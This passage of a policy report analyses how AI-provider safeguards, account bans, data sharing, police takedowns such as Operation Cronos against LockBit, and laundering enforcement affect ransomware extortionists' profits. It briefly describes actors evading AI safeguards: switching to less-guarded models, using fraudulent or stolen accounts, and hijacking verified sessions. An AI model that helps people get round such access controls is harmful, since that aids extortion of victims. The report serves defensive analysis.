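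An individual who wants this access from OpenAI has to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The user also needs a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. Existing members had to adopt the key by October 1, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids organizations to pass their access on to customers, a rule aimed at the same gap that resellers exploit.

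These checks let real testers work with fewer false alarms and attach a verified name to the most dangerous requests. A criminal who passes them under a real name is much more likely to be arrested.

Determined criminals can get around some identity checks. Besides its extortion, GTG-50020 created accounts with automated identity verification on exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks and then took over the verified sessions. Although these were not AI services, the identities it captured could also have been useful for opening AI accounts.

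The same group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, which is some evidence that access restrictions can work. In its 2026 report, Anthropic also found no criminal or other malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That could mean the safeguards discouraged attackers, that few of them had access, or that Anthropic missed some misuse.

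Stronger safeguards on one model may also lead users to switch to less protected ones. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because their safeguards were weaker. Zhipu wanted training data, but an extortionist has the same reason to look for the least guarded model that is capable enough.

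### Sharing between providers

If only one provider bans a criminal, the criminal can move to another. If providers share the traces of an attack, several could ban the same attacker. The best outcome was in the North Korean case, where Google's published intelligence helped identify accounts on a competitor's service before anyone used them.

Companies also see different parts of an operation. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on attacks that used hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware. Anthropic later described a Russian espionage group that had used Claude to run attacks with the same method. Microsoft's report covered how the attacks reached their victims, while Anthropic could see how the attackers built their tools. In an extortion case, sharing similar findings could connect an AI account with a victim, a leak site and a payment address.

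The traces don't last long, however. A network address becomes useless once the criminal stops using it, and banning everyone who uses it later would ban innocent people. A shared description of how the criminal works lasts longer but produces more false alarms, because security testers may work the same way.

Sharing also requires companies to trust one another. Aurora's operators used models from both Anthropic and Moonshot, but Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. A criminal among those customers would have been using Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic would have seen only the fraudulent account that forwarded the request.

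### How much a ban takes from the extortionist

A ban matters less to an extortionist who can attack many targets before it happens. Let B be what the extortionist loses in time and money when a provider closes an account, and n the number of targets attacked between bans. Bans then add B/n to what the extortionist spends per target.

If the extortionist can use another model, bans can't reduce profit below what that model would earn. With the first model, the profit per target is

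p·k·R − c − B/n − e

An extortionist may earn less with a substitute model because it makes more mistakes or writes less persuasive demands. The extortionist switches when the substitute becomes more profitable than the current model.

In the next example, 5% of victims pay when the extortionist uses the commercial model, and each payment brings in $90,000. A ban costs $2,000. With an open-weight model, each attack takes twice as much work and only 4% of victims pay.

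| Model and speed of detection | Cost per target | Profit per target |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, no bans | $900 | $3,600 |
| Commercial model, ban after every 17 targets | $1,018 | $3,482 |
| Commercial model, ban after every target | $2,900 | $1,600 |
| Open-weight model | $1,800 | $1,800 |

*All figures are invented, and the expected penalty is zero.*

A ban after 17 targets, the number in the GTG-2002 case, reduces profit by only 3%. If the provider bans the extortionist after every target, the extortionist does better to switch to the open-weight model and keep half the profit instead of losing it all. If the extortionist uses a stolen account, the cost of a ban, B, may be little more than the price of another stolen key.

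The substitute model is much less useful against a well-defended network like the one in the Zero Energy test, which GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised. An extortionist limited to a model of that strength would earn nothing there, so vetted access to stronger models could protect such networks until open-weight models catch up. Vetted access would do less for organizations with old, unfixed flaws.

Giving evidence to the police could add more to an extortionist's expected costs than the ban does. If a provider's evidence led to an arrest in 1% of campaigns, and an arrest cost the extortionist $450,000, the expected penalty would be $4,500 per campaign. Spread over 17 targets, that is about $265 each, which would raise the break-even payment rate from 1% to 1.3% for an attack that costs $900. If the provider caught each campaign after its first target, the $4,500 would be spread over only one target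 and the rate would rise to 6%, as in the first section's example.

A criminal who used a stolen account would be less likely to be arrested, since its payment details and registered name belong to someone else. Even if the account is the criminal's own, a referral to law enforcement may not result in charges. Anthropic's report on GTG-2002 has not yet led to a public indictment.

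## Police action: the LockBit takedown

Evidence from an AI provider may never lead to an arrest, but police can reduce an extortionist's income without arresting anyone. The best-documented attempt is Operation Cronos, a campaign against the ransomware group LockBit. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led it with the FBI and partners from nine other countries. The police had many ways to hurt LockBit because it had an administrator, a well-known brand and nearly 200 affiliates, but they have fewer ways to hurt a lone operator with an AI agent.

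### What the police seized and revealed

Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* reports that LockBit's websites went down on February 19, 2024. According to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*, officers had infiltrated the group's network and taken over the control panel where affiliates built their ransomware. They also took the group's leak site, source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys. Their partners shut down 28 affiliates' servers, froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine.

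The police then used LockBit's own leak site to embarrass it, posting countdowns to each new revelation. The FBI's Brett Leatherman said the goal was to make LockBit "radioactive" (Axios, *Dealing a lasting blow to a ransomware ring*, 2025).

On May 7, 2024, the NCA and its partners named the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that US prosecutors charged him with 26 counts. A third round of police action followed in October. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes several arrests, including that of a suspected LockBit developer who had gone on vacation.

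### How each step attacked LockBit's income

A victim who gets a free decryption key has no reason to buy one. The police had more than 2,500 keys by May, but the keys help only with past attacks, and many victims of those attacks had presumably already paid or rebuilt their systems. The NCA had contacted nearly 240 British victims by then but did not report how many avoided paying.

Exposure made it harder for LockBit to keep affiliates. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* gives figures from the seized systems:

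| LockBit affiliates before the takedown | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified by the NCA | 194 |
| Built at least one attack | 148 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 |

Up to 114 affiliates had paid thousands to join and earned nothing. This was bad publicity for LockBit, which recruited by promising wealth. Two major criminal forums banned its leader, and by May the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69.

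The sanctions created a legal risk for victims. LockBit's affiliates collected the ransom themselves and sent 20% to the administrator, who alone could decrypt the files. Anyone who bought a key after May 2024 was sending money to a person under sanctions. In October the NCA also named a senior member of Evil Corp as a LockBit affiliate, so paying the other 80% could be illegal too. But an affiliate can avoid the sanctions on the administrator by joining another group, so sanctions damage a ransomware brand more than its affiliates.

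The police also found data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it. Coveware says many advisers had recommended paying because they thought LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its promises. After the discovery, LockBit and other groups that sold the same promise lost credibility, which LockBit could not restore by replacing its servers.

Victims took time to react, though. The payment rate in Coveware's cases rose that spring before falling again. The takedown also left much of the stolen data online, because the police did not seize the separate site where LockBit hosted it.

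### LockBit's attempted return

For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (2025), Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues checked the group's leak site every six hours for 532 days. The site was back five days after the takedown. On May 10, three days after the police named Khoroshev, LockBit posted a burst of new and old victims.

The NCA found that LockBit was inflating its victim list with victims from before the takedown and victims of other groups. LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. Pa Pa and colleagues also saw a lasting decline in new victims, which steepened after the October arrests.

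They also looked at how long before the deadline victims' names disappeared from the site, since early removal may indicate payment. Before the takedown, many names disappeared more than ten days early. Afterward, nearly all of these removals came in the last five days before the deadline. Pa Pa and colleagues infer that victims took LockBit's threats less seriously and waited longer to pay. This is plausible, but LockBit sometimes removed names for other reasons, and weaker affiliates may have attacked different kinds of victims.

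A few victims may have ended up worse off after the takedown. LockBit had earlier offered to sell or destroy the data of 83 victims, at an average price of about $905,000. It never relisted 77 of them. The other six reappeared without a price, and LockBit probably published their data for free.

In December 2024 LockBit launched a new version and invited anyone to join for $777. It later regained some ground, but then listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026, according to figures from the security company Check Point reported in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). In the third quarter, it dropped out of the ten largest groups.

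### What the leaked panel shows about payments

On May 7, 2025, exactly a year after Khoroshev's exposure, someone published the database behind LockBit's new control panel, with data from December 18, 2024, to April 29, 2025. In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues checked the data against Bitcoin transactions and identified 118 victims. Of these, 81 negotiated and 18 paid a total of about $2.46 million.

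One payment accounted for about $2 million of this. The leak cut that negotiation short, so Gray and colleagues worked out the sum from LockBit's commission. The other 17 payments averaged about $27,000. By comparison, FinCEN found a median of $156,880 for LockBit incidents between 2022 and 2024.

FinCEN's reports link LockBit to $252.4 million over those three years, an average of $7 million a month. The new panel brought in about $570,000 a month, 92% less. The comparison is rough because FinCEN's total includes attempted payments. LockBit also said the leak affected only a "lite" panel, so experienced affiliates may have used a different one. But Chainalysis, in a report cited by *Inside LockBit*, also found that the group's revenue fell by almost 80%.

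Whether LockBit's victims became much more likely to refuse payment is less clear. Gray and colleagues report that the share of attacks ending in payment fell from 54.1% before the takedown to 11.5% on the new panel, where 18 of 156 attacks on companies led to payment. However, the 54.1% matches the NCA's count of affiliates, in which 80 of the 148 who built attacks were paid, so it appears to be a share of affiliates rather than victims.

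A fairer comparison would use affiliates for both periods. On the new panel, 54 affiliates built ransomware, and at most 18 of them received a ransom. The share who were paid thus fell from 54% to 33% or less, but the later affiliates had only four months to earn anything.

On the new panel, 15% of victims paid, or 22% of those who negotiated. Coveware reported a payment rate of 26% in the spring of 2025, so LockBit's victims were not dramatically less willing to pay than others. The group seems to have lost more income from losing its best affiliates and attacking victims who could pay only small sums than from victims refusing to pay.

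Estimates of how much LockBit had earned before the takedown vary widely. BleepingComputer reports that the NCA put the total extorted at $1 billion, while the US Department of Justice counted over $500 million in ransom payments. KrebsOnSecurity, citing the charges against Khoroshev, reports at least $100 million, which may be his own share because it is 20% of $500 million.

### Did police action reduce total payments?

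The fall in FinCEN's payment total for 2024 coincided with the LockBit takedown.

| Year | Incidents | Total payments | Average per incident | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,206 | About $620 million | About $515,000 | $124,097 |
| 2023 | 1,512 | About $1.1 billion | About $728,000 | $175,000 |
| 2024 | 1,476 | About $734 million | About $497,000 | $155,257 |

*The 2022 total is calculated from FinCEN's reported 77% rise in 2023. FinCEN's total for all three years suggests that it may have been lower.*

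The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) says the fall was "potentially" due to police action against two groups, LockBit and ALPHV (also called BlackCat). The negotiator Angelo Martino had secretly helped ALPHV. FinCEN links ALPHV to $395.3 million over the three years, far more than it links to LockBit.

US authorities disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, but it kept operating. It closed in March 2024, after an affiliate accused its administrators of keeping a $22 million ransom paid by Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims. Police pressure may have encouraged the administrators to take the money and leave, but they shut the group down themselves.

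By a rough calculation, these two groups could explain about 80% of the $366 million fall. If they earned nearly all their money in the 26 months before March 2024, ALPHV averaged about $182 million a year and LockBit about $116 million, so ALPHV's collapse could have mattered more than Operation Cronos. The 80% figure is an upper estimate, because LockBit kept earning some money and other groups hired some of the affiliates.

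Victims with good backups can refuse to pay, so better recovery is another possible cause, but the loss of two groups that extorted large companies fits FinCEN's data better. Almost all of FinCEN's reports concern victims who paid or tried to pay, so widespread refusal should have reduced the number of incidents, which barely changed. The median payment fell by only 11%, while the average per incident fell by 32%, which suggests that the main change was fewer or smaller payments at the top of the range. Backups could also have contributed to this by helping large victims bargain.

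The fall may also look bigger than it was. Payments in 2023 were unusually high, and the 2024 average per incident was close to the 2022 level. FinCEN counted only reports filed by February 1, 2025, so banks had little time to report attacks from late 2024. The figures are consistent with an effect from police action, but they don't show how much of the fall was due to that rather than to ALPHV's collapse or a return to normal after a record year.

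### How long takedowns last

Earlier operations against botnets, networks of hijacked computers, mostly had short-lived effects. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) describes a study of spam botnets in which the effect of most takedowns was minimal after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when operations included seizures.

 A ransomware group differs from a spam network because it also depends on a reputation that new equipment can't restore.

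*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, examined 29 interventions against ransomware groups, using 12,250 victims listed on leak sites between February 2020 and March 2024. Of the 17 groups with an active leak site at the time, eight continued, seven stopped and two changed their names. Groups most often stopped after a takedown of their leak site, although nine of the 13 experts interviewed had expected such takedowns to be mainly symbolic. Those that continued usually listed fewer victims than before.

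Some of the seven groups might have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. But the police tended to choose large, long-lived groups, which may be more likely to survive. A firmer result would require comparing them with similar groups that the police left alone. The data end two weeks after the LockBit takedown, too soon to measure its lasting effects.

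Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. LockBit's history somewhat supports this, because its listings partly recovered after the first operation and then fell further after the later arrests.

### Where the affiliates went

When affiliates leave a damaged group, they take their skills with them. The leaked panel shows that some affiliates stayed with LockBit and others joined it from elsewhere. At least seven people from the old LockBit apparently used the new panel. One victim of another group, RansomHub, learned during negotiations that the affiliate who had attacked it had switched to LockBit and brought the stolen data along.

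Meurs and colleagues found little displacement, but they tracked groups rather than individual affiliates, because leak sites don't identify affiliates. If 50 affiliates leave one group and join five others, the first group's decline is easy to see, but the increase at each of the others may look like ordinary growth.

By 2026, victims were spread across many more groups. Check Point's figures, reported by Davison, show the change within a single year.

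| Quarter of 2026 | Share of listed victims held by the ten largest groups | Active groups |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 71% | – |
| April–June | 58% | 91 |
| July–September | 49% | 117 |

Listed victims reached a record 2,830 in the third quarter, and 42 groups appeared for the first time. "Lone Wolf" was the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter, at 17%.

Operation Cronos probably contributed to this change by making criminals wary of large groups, but most of it came two years later. AI tools have made it easier to launch a new brand, and criminals also attack one another. In September 2026, ShinyHunters broke into CL0P's leak site and claimed to have taken its source code and internal logs.

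Fragmentation limits what the next takedown can achieve. Qilin, the largest group, had 13% of listed victims in the third quarter. If the police destroyed it and two-thirds of its attacks moved to other groups, the total would fall by only about 4%.

*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, therefore separates effects on one group from effects on the whole criminal market. It also compares interventions by their severity, reach, duration and the signal they send. LockBit suffered severe and lasting damage, but the number of victims and groups in the market kept growing.

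### Laundering and hosting services

Police can affect many groups at once by attacking a service those groups share. In June 2026 the FBI, Europol and other agencies took down AudiA6, a cryptocurrency laundering service (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). US prosecutors accused two men of laundering $389 million through it (News Radio 96.7, 2026, *DOJ Charges Two in $389M Crypto Laundering Case*). Police arrested both men in Georgia, and they face extradition to the United States.

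The operation could reduce extortionists' income by raising other launderers' fees, which would lower k, the share of the ransom an extortionist keeps. Seized records could also identify customers. The $389 million is past business, though, and customers may have moved to a competitor. To measure the effect, investigators could compare laundering fees before and after the takedown and count the customers they arrest.

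Hosting is another shared service. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to LockBit affiliates. Sanctions can make reliable servers scarcer, but a server is easier to replace than a way to cash out. If moving to a new host costs an extortionist $1,000 and the new server lasts for 20 targets, the cost per target rises by only $50.

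Ransom money also tends to pass through a few places. *Inside LockBit* traced 19 payment addresses and found that affiliates had immediately sent about 26% of the money to three cryptocurrency exchanges. Several of the other trails led to two addresses that belonged to exchanges. Each address had handled more than 200,000 bitcoins, so an exchange has to quickly identify the ransom among other customers' deposits rather than freeze the whole address.

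Criminals already give up money to avoid being traced. Some LockBit affiliates offered victims a discount of about 20%, or $30,000 on a $150,000 ransom, for paying in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace than Bitcoin. Few victims seem to pay in Monero, since Bitcoin made up 97% of the payments in FinCEN's data.

### An extortionist without a group

Much of Operation Cronos would not work against one person with an AI agent. That person has no affiliates to frighten away and no established brand to ruin. Sanctions are of little use until police identify the person, and a seized server may hold the keys for only a few victims. Evidence that criminals keep stolen data after being paid would still help discourage payment, because victims have even less reason to trust a stranger than an established gang.

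The lone extortionist still has to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money. An AI agent can open wallets and split payments, but it can't make an exchange accept suspicious funds. Laundering is also a stage where punishment remains effective when attacks become cheap. Let q be the expected penalty for laundering one ransom. Leaving aside any other penalty, the profit per target is

p·(k·R − q) − c

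If q is larger than k·R, the extortionist loses money on every ransom, even if attacks cost nothing and every victim pays.

The next table uses a ransom of $150,000, a payment rate of 5% and a cost of $900 per target. An arrest costs the extortionist $450,000.

| Conditions for laundering | Average kept per ransom, after expected penalty | Profit per target | Break-even payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
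| Fee of 10% | $135,000 | $5,850 | 0.7% |
| Fee of 30% | $105,000 | $4,350 | 0.9% |
| Fee of 30%, and exchanges freeze half of the money | $52,500 | $1,725 | 1.7% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of arrest per ransom | $7,500 | −$525 | 12% |

*All figures are invented.*

Higher fees alone barely affect the break-even rate. Freezing funds affects it more, and a real chance of arrest each time the extortionist cashes out affects it most. In the last row, raising that chance from 10% to 12% would make extortion unprofitable at any payment rate.

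Few police forces could achieve such a rate today, especially against someone in a country that doesn't extradite its citizens. An extortionist can also wait years before moving the money. But an arrested launderer's records may cover hundreds of customers, including people who worked alone, whom investigators could not have found through a ransomware group.
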